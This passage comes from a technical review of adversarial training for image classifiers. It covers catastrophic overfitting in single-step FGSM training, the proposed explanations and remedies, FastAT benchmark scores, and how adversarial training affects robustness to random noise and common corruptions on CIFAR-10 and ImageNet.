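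The perturbations became smaller during training, but their directions spread out more. This suggests that the later training images share less that a network could apply to new images. The evidence is correlational but consistent. When Tian and Mao penalised large weights more strongly, both the robust generalisation gap and the new networks' error fell.

### Training on a distribution of perturbations

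If training on one attack leaves a network too specialised, a natural remedy is to train on a wider range of perturbations. Dong and colleagues proposed adversarial distributional training, in which the inner maximisation searches for a whole distribution of harmful changes around each image. The objective is

min over θ of E [ max over p of ( E_{δ∼p} L(θ, x + δ, y) + λH(p) ) ]

The distribution p covers only changes inside the ball. Its entropy, H(p), is higher when p is more spread out, and λ sets how much the entropy counts. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its weight on the worst change, because an average loss cannot exceed the maximum. The method would then reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

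In the simplest version, each pixel value has its own Gaussian distribution, and a tanh function maps the samples into the allowed range. The attack adjusts the mean and spread of every Gaussian in seven steps, using five samples per step, so it takes about five times as long as PGD with the same number of steps. Two faster versions train a second network to produce the distributions.

The learned distributions produced more varied results than PGD with random restarts. Two samples for the same image were on average 1.95 apart in the l2 norm, compared with 1.56 for two PGD results. But PGD training protected a network about equally well against both attacks, even though they search the same ball in very different ways. The three versions of the new attack left between 49.97% and 50.46% accuracy, and PGD-20 left 50.03%.

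The table compares CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every white-box attack in the comparison.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 50.03% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 70.85% | 68.81% | 37.40% |
| Adversarial distributional training | 86.89% | 52.18% | 51.69% | 50.56% |

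Feature scattering's accuracy under PGD-20 is almost twice its accuracy under all the attacks together, which is the problem the new method was meant to solve. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that PGD training does not have this problem. Their method still improved on PGD training by 2.3 points in the last column, perhaps because training on more varied examples made the loss flatter around each image.

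Much of the advantage disappeared when Dong and colleagues compared their method with a better baseline, PGD training with early stopping and the other settings recommended by Rice and colleagues. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 54.52% for PGD training and 55.43% for the best version of the new method, a gain of 0.9 points. With 100 steps, the gain was 0.8 points. AutoAttack, a stronger test, lowered the reported accuracy of the networks from Mądry and colleagues and from Rice and colleagues by 3 to 5 points, so a lead of less than one point under PGD may not hold under AutoAttack.

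Adversarial distributional training did not replace PGD, and the record CIFAR-10 network of 2024 was still trained on PGD examples. The case for varying the training attack is much stronger when the alternative is a single-step attack, because a network trained on FGSM examples at this radius can have almost no robustness to PGD.

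## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Single-step adversarial training replaces PGD with FGSM, sometimes from a random start, and needs only two gradients per image. It can work well for many epochs, but then, within about one epoch, the network can lose almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still withstanding the attack used in training. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and it is the clearest case in which a change of step size defeats an adversarially trained network.

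A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image moves in the direction of the FGSM attack, and the network's prediction depends on how far it has moved:

| Distance from the original image | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Less than 3/255 | Correct |
| 3/255 to 6/255 | Wrong |
| More than 6/255, up to 8/255 | Correct |

After catastrophic overfitting, an FGSM step of 8/255 skips over smaller perturbations that the network misclassifies and reaches an image it classifies correctly. Two steps of 2/255 search the same ball but stop at 4/255, where the prediction is wrong. If the loss peaks among the misclassified images, further small steps won't carry the attack far past them, because the gradient beyond the peak points back towards it. A single FGSM step of 4/255 would also succeed, even though the step of 8/255 fails. Training can't correct these errors while it uses only the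 image at 8/255, where the loss is already low.

After catastrophic overfitting, PGD fools the network even on its training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) therefore describes the problem as overfitting to a weak attack.

### Training step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255

Single-step training had a poor reputation after Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network failed completely against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, showed that it could produce networks nearly as robust as PGD training does if each attack started at a random point in the ball. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and tested it against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

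With a random start, the share of pixel values that end at the edge of the ball is the step size divided by the ball's full width, 16/255. The table lists this share beside the measured accuracy.

| Training attack | Pixel values at the edge | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 8/255, no random start | 100% | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Step of 8/255, random start | 50% | 85.32% | 44.01% |
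| Step of 10/255, random start | 63% | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Step of 16/255, random start | 100% | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups gave 50.69% accuracy under attack but took 69 minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for each of these runs. In a finer sweep of training step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy rose until 10/255, because longer steps make a stronger attack, but fell to zero above 11/255.

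Wong and colleagues named the failure and suggested that the training images were too uniform. If every pixel value moves by the full radius, the network may become robust only to changes of that size. Consistent with this, when they attacked collapsed networks with PGD, the changes tended to lie further inside the ball than when they attacked robust networks. But uniformity can't be the whole explanation, because training still collapses at a step size of 12/255, where a quarter of the pixel values end inside the ball.

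Chance also affects whether catastrophic overfitting occurs. The randomised FGSM of Tramèr and colleagues uses half the radius for its random step and half for its gradient step, so every pixel changes by −ε, 0 or ε. When Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks this way, the mean robust accuracy was 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36.1 points. A uniform random start and a full step gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

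When single-step training doesn't collapse, its robustness is genuine. Wong and colleagues used an exact verification method on small MNIST networks and proved that 96.8% of test digits were safe from every change within a radius of 0.1 after single-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

### Boundary distortion

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) found that networks misclassified some points between the original image and the end of the FGSM step, as in the one-dimensional example. They call this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they took the images that a network classified correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and tested 100 points along the step. Distortion is the share of these images that the network misclassified at one or more of the points.

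A CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 epochs with a random start and steps of 10/255 first showed distortion at epoch 22, just as its accuracy under seven-step PGD collapsed. The distortion disappeared at epoch 45, and the robustness returned. Around epoch 72 the distortion came back, and the network never recovered. Networks trained with two-step PGD or TRADES never showed distortion.

The collapsed networks were more accurate under FGSM than without an attack. Averaged over three runs, their accuracy was 84.5% on unaltered test images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.1% under 50-step PGD. FGSM must therefore have moved many misclassified images into the right class. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the images that the network had classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%, almost the same as with no attack.

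Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested scaled-down FGSM perturbations on a network whose training collapsed at epoch 13. Before the collapse, larger perturbations reduced accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full perturbation size, or 1.6/255, and rose as the perturbation grew beyond that. In every later epoch, perturbations at 20% of full size reduced accuracy more than those at 60% or 100%.

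They also resumed training from epoch 12 and tested the network batch by batch, with 196 batches to an epoch:

| Batches | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Effect of moving in the FGSM direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | Still robust | Longer changes do more damage |
| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | Changes of every length lose their effect |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | Short changes do more damage than long ones |

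The model had already lost its robustness to PGD when errors appeared along the FGSM direction, so the distortion probably didn't start this collapse. Kim and colleagues also tracked a collapse batch by batch, in epoch 71, and found that distortion rose as the collapse set in. They trained with a random start, while Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used plain FGSM here, so the loss of robustness and the distortion may occur closer together when training uses a random start.

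A different single-step attack can also cause a collapse without this distortion. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network on one iteration of DeepFool, which adjusts the size of the change for each image. PGD-10 accuracy began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. Larger changes still did more damage than smaller ones, but DeepFool's changes had shrunk until they no longer fooled the network. In both kinds of training, the decision boundary ended up much closer to the images, and the training attack failed to reach it.

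### The collapse at finer resolution

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Measured once per epoch, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% with no consistent warning. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, or about every quarter of an epoch. Most of the damage occurred between two consecutive checkpoints:

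| Measure | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Angle between the training attack and PGD | 35° | 90° |

Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. An angle of 90 degrees therefore means that FGSM's direction had become no closer to PGD's than a random one would be. The network was in effect training on harmless images, which would explain why its ordinary accuracy rose.

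Measuring the angle often enough gives some warning of catastrophic overfitting. In measurements taken every 50 batches, the angle widened from about 38 to 71 degrees over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy fell only afterward.

Individual images failed at different times. Pan tested 1,000 validation images with the same random starts at every checkpoint. Of the images that were robust at first, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The early failures tended to have small logit margins before catastrophic overfitting began. In a second training run, a similar set of images failed first (the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images.

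The collapse ends in gradient masking. PGD with three steps of 2/255 left 86% of images correctly classified, but PGD-10 broke the network's defense. In the one-dimensional example, two such steps were enough to find the error. Attacking the real network takes more steps because its gradients also point the first few in unhelpful directions.

Even PGD with many steps can overstate the remaining robustness. Two networks that collapsed under a related training method kept about 25% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Researchers usually detect a collapse by running a short PGD attack during training. Wong and colleagues, for example, used five steps on a single batch. Pan's results show that an attack this short can miss a collapse.

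### Weight drift

Pan explains the collapse as a movement of the weights that the training loss barely registers. The evidence comes from comparing the current weights with their exponential moving average, which changes after every batch by

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

Here w denotes the current weights and w̄ the averaged weights. A sudden change in w takes thousands of batches to show up fully in w̄. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 while the current weights lost their robustness.

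Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at each point:

w(a) = w̄ + a(w − w̄), with a from 0 to 1

For checkpoints after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its initial value along this line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Gradient descent barely pushes the weights back where the training loss is nearly flat. If random fluctuations moved the weights away, averaging over many batches would cancel most of the movement.

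This is a good explanation of why training doesn't recover, but not of what starts the collapse. Pan's measurements come mostly from plain FGSM training, where Pan reports that the drift is biased and eventually moves the average with it. Random fluctuation can't produce a consistent bias, so something in FGSM training must push the weights in that direction.

The loss may also be less flat than it appears. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing, which moves part of each label's weight from the true class to the others. If it spreads 40% of the weight evenly over all ten classes, the loss can't fall below 1.44, while random guessing gives 2.30. A 7.5% change is then a considerable part of that range. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw accuracy under FGSM jump on the training images during the collapse, which suggests that the collapse does lower the training loss.

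### Other explanations

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) attributes the collapse to local non-linearity. In collapsed networks, the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby are almost at right angles, so the single gradient FGSM uses is not reliable across the perturbation ball.

They also argue that random starts help mainly by making the perturbations smaller, and that the randomness itself isn't important. With a step of 8/255, a random start reduces the root-mean-square change per pixel value from 8/255 to about 6.5/255. This delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. In their experiments, plain FGSM training failed at radii above 6/255, and the version with a random start failed above 9/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who used a different learning-rate schedule and step size, put the limits at 5/255 and 8/255.

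However, length can't be the only cause. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but stopped projecting the altered image back into the ball. With a radius and step of 8/255, this raises the root-mean-square change to about 9.2/255, more than in plain FGSM. The network still trained without collapsing at every radius up to 11/255. At 8/255, its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 47.6%, compared with 43.6% when they projected the images.

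Some images contribute more to the collapse than others. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) ranked CIFAR-10 training images by the average size of their gradients in a stable run, then trained a new network with steps of 14/255 to make it collapse. The loss first became distorted around the tenth of images with the largest gradients, peaking in the middle of the ball. They also trained networks on different subsets of the images for the same number of iterations. None collapsed with steps of 10/255, but as the steps grew, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first.

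Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, link collapse to images that the network classifies with low confidence. They split every batch into four groups by confidence and doubled the radius to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when they did this for the most confident group, but was prone to collapse when they did it for the least confident group, most of which the network misclassified. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues, since cross-entropy tends to have larger gradients when the true class has a low probability. It also fits Pan's finding that images with small logit margins fail first.

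In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues propose that the network learns to recognise the attack itself. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants by adding a trigger pattern to training images. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to an image, so the change may carry information about that label. A network that uses the FGSM pattern to identify the label would be accurate on FGSM images but defenceless against other attacks. This would also explain why the collapsed networks of Kim and colleagues were more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images.

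To test the idea, they added a term to the training loss that discouraged attack patterns common to a whole class. At a radius of 16/255, ordinary single-step training with a random start ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD-10. With the extra term, accuracy was 44.2% under FGSM and 34.0% under PGD-10. They also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and penalising these weights prevented the collapse in all three runs.

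Other evidence in the same paper fits less well with class-specific triggers. The attack patterns formed separate clusters for different classes in a stable network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. Zhao and colleagues call the triggers weak and say they are only a small part of the pattern in one of the two methods they studied.

Penalties on gradient differences, class patterns and outlying weights can all prevent a collapse in some settings, so a remedy's success is only limited evidence for the theory behind it. There is stronger evidence for the order of events, in which FGSM's direction stops matching PGD's, images close to the decision boundary are the first to lose their robustness, and the training loss then does little to restore it. It is still unclear what first turns the FGSM direction away from the harmful changes.

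### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy under PGD drops and keep an earlier version of the network. Wong and colleagues did this with plain FGSM training and got 38.9% accuracy under PGD instead of zero. But accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.1%, because training had ended too soon.

Gradient alignment tries to keep the loss close to a straight slope. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

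E [ 1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)) ]

where η is a random change inside the ball. The penalty is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Minimising it requires derivatives of gradients, which makes training about five times slower than ordinary training, according to Huang and colleagues. It doesn't always work at larger radii either. In the backdoor study, it collapsed in all three runs at 16/255.

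N-FGSM, a method from 2022, draws the random start from a wider range than the perturbation ball and adjusts the FGSM step accordingly. Like training without projection, it exposes the network to images beyond the nominal radius. It adds no gradient computations, so it takes about as long as FGSM with an ordinary random start.

Kim and colleagues instead look for errors along the FGSM step. They divide the step into equal parts, test the network at the end of each part and train on the first point with a wrong prediction. If every prediction is correct, they use the full step. In the one-dimensional example, three test points would lie at about 2.7/255, 5.3/255 and 8/255, and the network would train on the error at 5.3/255. The check can miss narrow intervals of error, such as one from 3/255 to 5/255, which would fall between two test points.

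Kim and colleagues' single-step method adapts the size of the perturbation to each image. With three test points, it took 3.9 hours to train for 200 epochs and reached 33.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 32.3% under AutoAttack. Seven-step PGD training took 11.1 hours and reached 40.5% and 39.4% under the same attacks. Kim and colleagues also trained a network with the same average perturbation size in each epoch, but used one size for every image. That network collapsed, which is good evidence that adapting the size to each image matters.

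Huang and colleagues adapt the step size without extra tests. The step for image i is

αᵢ = γ / (c + √vᵢ)

where vᵢ is a moving average of the squared size of the image's gradient, and γ and c are constants (γ here is unrelated to the tanh update rule). If c is small, an image with a gradient four times as large gets a step about a quarter as long. Each attack starts from the change found for the same image in the previous epoch, so even short steps can reach the edge of the ball over time. The training attack already computes the gradient, which makes the adjustment almost free.

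Zhao and colleagues' confidence-based method instead adapts the radius to the model's confidence on each image, from about 4/255 for the lowest confidence to about 12/255 for the highest. It also changes the labels of misclassified images to put less weight on the most probable wrong class.

Pan's remedy measures PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images after every epoch and replaces the current weights with their moving average if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value. In 600 epochs of healthy training, the largest drop was 6.5 points, while every collapse that Pan observed began with a drop of at least 9.6.

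The timing of the reset can determine whether the network stays robust. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the network ended at 7.9%. Resetting at a fixed epoch worked almost as well in the same run, so the averaged weights matter more than how the collapse is detected.

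The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average loses its robustness too. Pan therefore combined the reset with a training loss that keeps the network's outputs for unaltered and altered images close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, but only one of those last four needed a reset. Pan notes that four successes are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. One network trained without resets also lost its robustness on test images while its PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images stayed high, and Pan's check would not have detected this.

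### Scores on the FastAT benchmark

Many comparisons between these methods are unfair because the networks, training schedules or data differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods under the same conditions. They trained 18-layer residual networks for 100 epochs at a radius of 8/255, without extra data and with three random seeds. For each run, they selected the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images.

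The table shows average accuracy under AutoAttack and training time on CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Pan later tested the reset method under the same protocol.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
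| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| Gradient alignment | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

N-FGSM comes within 3 points of PGD training on every dataset and takes just over a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10. LIET, which removes label information from the training attack, comes even closer. Its success fits the idea that collapsed networks classify images using label information in the attack. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for unaltered and altered images, does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the two harder datasets.

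The single-step methods use weight averaging, so they should be compared with a version of PGD training that uses it too. Without averaging, PGD training scores only 44.33% on CIFAR-10, and many single-step methods would seem to beat it easily.

The scores don't show how often a method collapses. Plain FGSM has 37% accuracy in the table even though its training collapses, because Pan and Yao select the best version of the network from each run, and the averaged weights lose their robustness only late in training. A large spread between runs is a better sign of collapse. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce these figures. Under PGD-10, it averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so selecting networks by PGD-10 accuracy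 probably failed to exclude a collapsed one.

### Multi-step training at larger radii

There is little direct evidence on whether PGD training also collapses at a large enough radius, and most of it suggests that it does not. The networks that Kim and colleagues trained with two-step PGD and with TRADES stayed free of distortion, but that result is only for a radius of 8/255. On the FastAT benchmark, also at 8/255, the results of PGD training under AutoAttack varied by less than a quarter of a point between runs on all three datasets. The backdoor study states that multi-step training does not cause this kind of overfitting, and attributes the difference to the wider range of directions that PGD explores.

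*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that larger training radii make multi-step training more robust to some extent but do not improve FGSM, with or without a random start, because it collapses. The paper's proposed method, which makes the loss more linear near each image, could use larger radii with a single step.

PGD training with very few steps may also be prone to catastrophic overfitting. Plain FGSM training fails once its step exceeds about 5/255 or 6/255. Two-step PGD usually takes steps of 4/255 at a radius of 8/255, which is below this limit, but at a radius of 16/255 its steps would be 8/255. If the length of each step determines when the gradient becomes a poor guide, two-step training could collapse at the larger radius too. A second gradient might prevent this by correcting the direction halfway. Training with ten steps of 2/255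 would stay well below the single-step limit even at 16/255.

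## Random noise and common corruptions

Random noise is often much larger than the training radius, and the min-max objective does not constrain the network outside the ball. PGD training can still help there. On CIFAR-10 it has raised accuracy on most images with noise or blur but lowered it on foggy ones, and on ImageNet the results have been much worse.

### The size of Gaussian noise

Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared l2 length of the noise is a sum of 3,072 terms that average σ², so the length is almost always close to σ√3072, which is 5.54 when σ = 0.1. A corner of the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, where every value has moved by the full radius, is at an l2 distance of 1.74 from the original image.

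| Standard deviation | l2 length | Values that move more than 8/255 | Chance that the whole image stays in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.006% | 82% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 4.6% | 1 in 10⁶² |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 32% | 1 in 10⁵⁰⁹ |
| 0.1 (25.5/255) | 5.54 | 75% | 1 in 10¹⁸⁷⁰ |

The perturbation ball used in training contains most noisy images only if the noise is very faint. For stronger noise, accuracy depends on where the decision boundary lies outside the ball.

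### From noise errors to the decision boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, linked the two kinds of robustness through a simple geometric argument. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at an l2 distance d from an image. Noise parallel to the boundary has no effect on the prediction. The component perpendicular to it is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The network makes an error when this component exceeds d, so the error rate is

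μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 from the image. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. In an image of only three values, it would be 0.17 away, closer than the boundary.

| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
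|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

A network can therefore be right on 99% of noisy copies and still have an adversarial example very close to the original image. By the same formula, doubling the distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.23 to 0.46 would cut the error rate from 1% to about two in a million, so worst-case training could protect against noise far outside the ball of perturbations it trains on.

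How much l-infinity training helps against random noise depends on how the classifier weights the pixels. A flat decision boundary just outside the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 satisfies the min-max constraint whatever the weights, but its l2 distance from the input depends on them. If all 3,072 values have equal weight, the distance is 1.74, and noise with σ = 0.1 practically never crosses the boundary. If the classifier relies on a single value, the distance is 0.031, and the same noise crosses the boundary 38% of the time.

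Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both increased this distance and the noise level that the network tolerated, but adversarial training increased the distance more and the noise tolerance less.

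### Where the argument stops holding

This link can fail when the boundary is curved. Suppose a network is right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 from an image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.1 fall outside this sphere, but the nearest error is 5.71 from the image, compared with 0.23 for a flat boundary with the same error rate.

For any network, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), with equality for a flat boundary. In the sphere example, a typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, within the limit of 0.23. An error rate above zero in noise therefore guarantees that adversarial examples exist near noisy images, but does not guarantee that any exist near the clean image.

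Of the networks that Ford and colleagues tested against the flat-boundary formula, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues departed from it the most. Its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted from its error rate in noise. But PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true departure may be smaller.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a clearer exception. It resists PGD at a radius of 0.3, but Ford and colleagues found that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Pepper noise, which blacks out random pixels, reduced its accuracy to 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The thresholds in the network's first layer remove small changes, but larger ones can cross them, so the network can resist every attack tested within its radius and still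 misclassify many noisy images.

The link to noise is still useful for checking new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to rely on gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't hide the model's errors.

### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

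Gaussian noise is one of the common corruptions, which are changes to an image that no attacker chose. The standard tests, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 corruptions to the ordinary test images at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as low contrast and JPEG compression.

Ford and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10-C: the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary network, and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise varied between 0 and 0.1 from image to image. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five corruption severities.

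| Corruption | Ordinary training | PGD training | Gaussian noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of the full test | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The PGD-trained network is about 8 points less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images but 4.6 points more accurate on corrupted ones. Corruption lowers its accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network. Fog and low contrast are the main exceptions. At the highest severity, its accuracy is 44.2% in fog and 55.3% at low contrast, compared with 76.6% and 85.7% for the ordinary network.

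Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found the opposite on ImageNet-C. They compared two published adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152. Fog and contrast were again among the worst cases. Their averages with and without the noise corruptions imply that accuracy fell even on noise, from about 27% to 18% for the ResNet-50 and from about 33% to 31% for the ResNet-152.

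The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of unaltered images correctly, about 15 points below the ordinary network. Corruption lowered its accuracy by 31 points, compared with 36 for the ordinary network. Adversarial training had made it somewhat less sensitive to corruption, but not enough to offset its lower accuracy on unaltered images.

Training with random noise worked much better than training with adversarial examples in the same study. Rusak and colleagues took an ordinary ResNet-50 and continued its training with Gaussian noise on half of the images. A standard deviation of 0.5, which is very strong noise, worked best. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose to 49.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images barely fell. ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise, but accuracy without the noise corruptions also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

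They then combined random noise with worst-case training. A small second network learned to generate the noise that most increased the classifier's errors, drawn independently for each pixel, while the classifier trained on that noise. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C to 51.1%, but the gain over training with plain Gaussian noise was only 0.6 points when they excluded the noise corruptions.

File formats can also affect these results. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise against the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly, but only 10% accurate on the published test images, which had the same kind of noise but were saved as JPEGs, a difference people can barely see. Rusak and colleagues used the JPEGs, so ImageNet-C figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

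### The effect of the training radius

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, resolved much of this conflict by varying the training radius. Earlier studies had mostly tested published networks, trained with radii chosen to resist attacks. Kireev and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of l-infinity radii. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a radius of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255.

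The larger radius lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it, so the most robust network by the usual measure is a poor choice for common corruptions. With a radius of 1/255, the network still classified 93.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.1% after ordinary training.

Kireev and colleagues trained the best networks in this study with single-step attacks, not PGD. They used single-step attacks at small radii, where these work about as well as PGD, and switched to PGD-10 at 8/255 and above to avoid catastrophic overfitting. The networks trained at 1/255 and 8/255 therefore differ in attack as well as radius, though the difference in attack probably matters little.

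Results with l2 training follow the same pattern and show how much the best radius depends on the corruption:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | l2 radius 0.01 | l2 radius 0.1 | l2 radius 0.5 | l2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
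| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Training in an l2 ball of radius 0.1 raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 36 points, although that noise has an average l2 length of 2.2 to 5.3 in CIFAR-10-C. The flat-boundary formula predicts this kind of protection. Across all the corruptions, the average l2 change ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest change in brightness, so even the smallest is more than four times the training radius.

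Accuracy depends on the type of corruption as well as its size. Fog and brightness produce changes of similar size, but at a training radius of 0.1, accuracy is 77.5% in fog and 92.0% under brightness changes.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on images with fog or low contrast at every radius in the table, including the smallest, possibly because it teaches the network to ignore small differences between pixels. If contrast falls to a tenth, a difference of 60 between an object and its background shrinks to 6, which is less than the usual radius of 8. But this doesn't easily explain the losses at an l2 radius of 0.01, where the perturbations used in training are far too small to hide any visible detail.

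At the same radius of 8/255, Ford and colleagues saw an improvement and Kireev and colleagues saw a slight loss, which the latter attribute to differences in architecture and training settings. Ford and colleagues used a wider network. Wider networks also did better in Kireev and colleagues' study, reaching 84.8% with l-infinity training at the best radius.

On ImageNet, adversarial training with a smaller radius avoids the harm but brings little benefit. Kireev and colleagues used a 100-class subset and chose the best radius for each norm. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with l-infinity training and 48.4% with l2 training. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave 55.2%. On two sets of naturally difficult or unusual images, including paintings and sculptures, neither kind of adversarial training improved on ordinary training.

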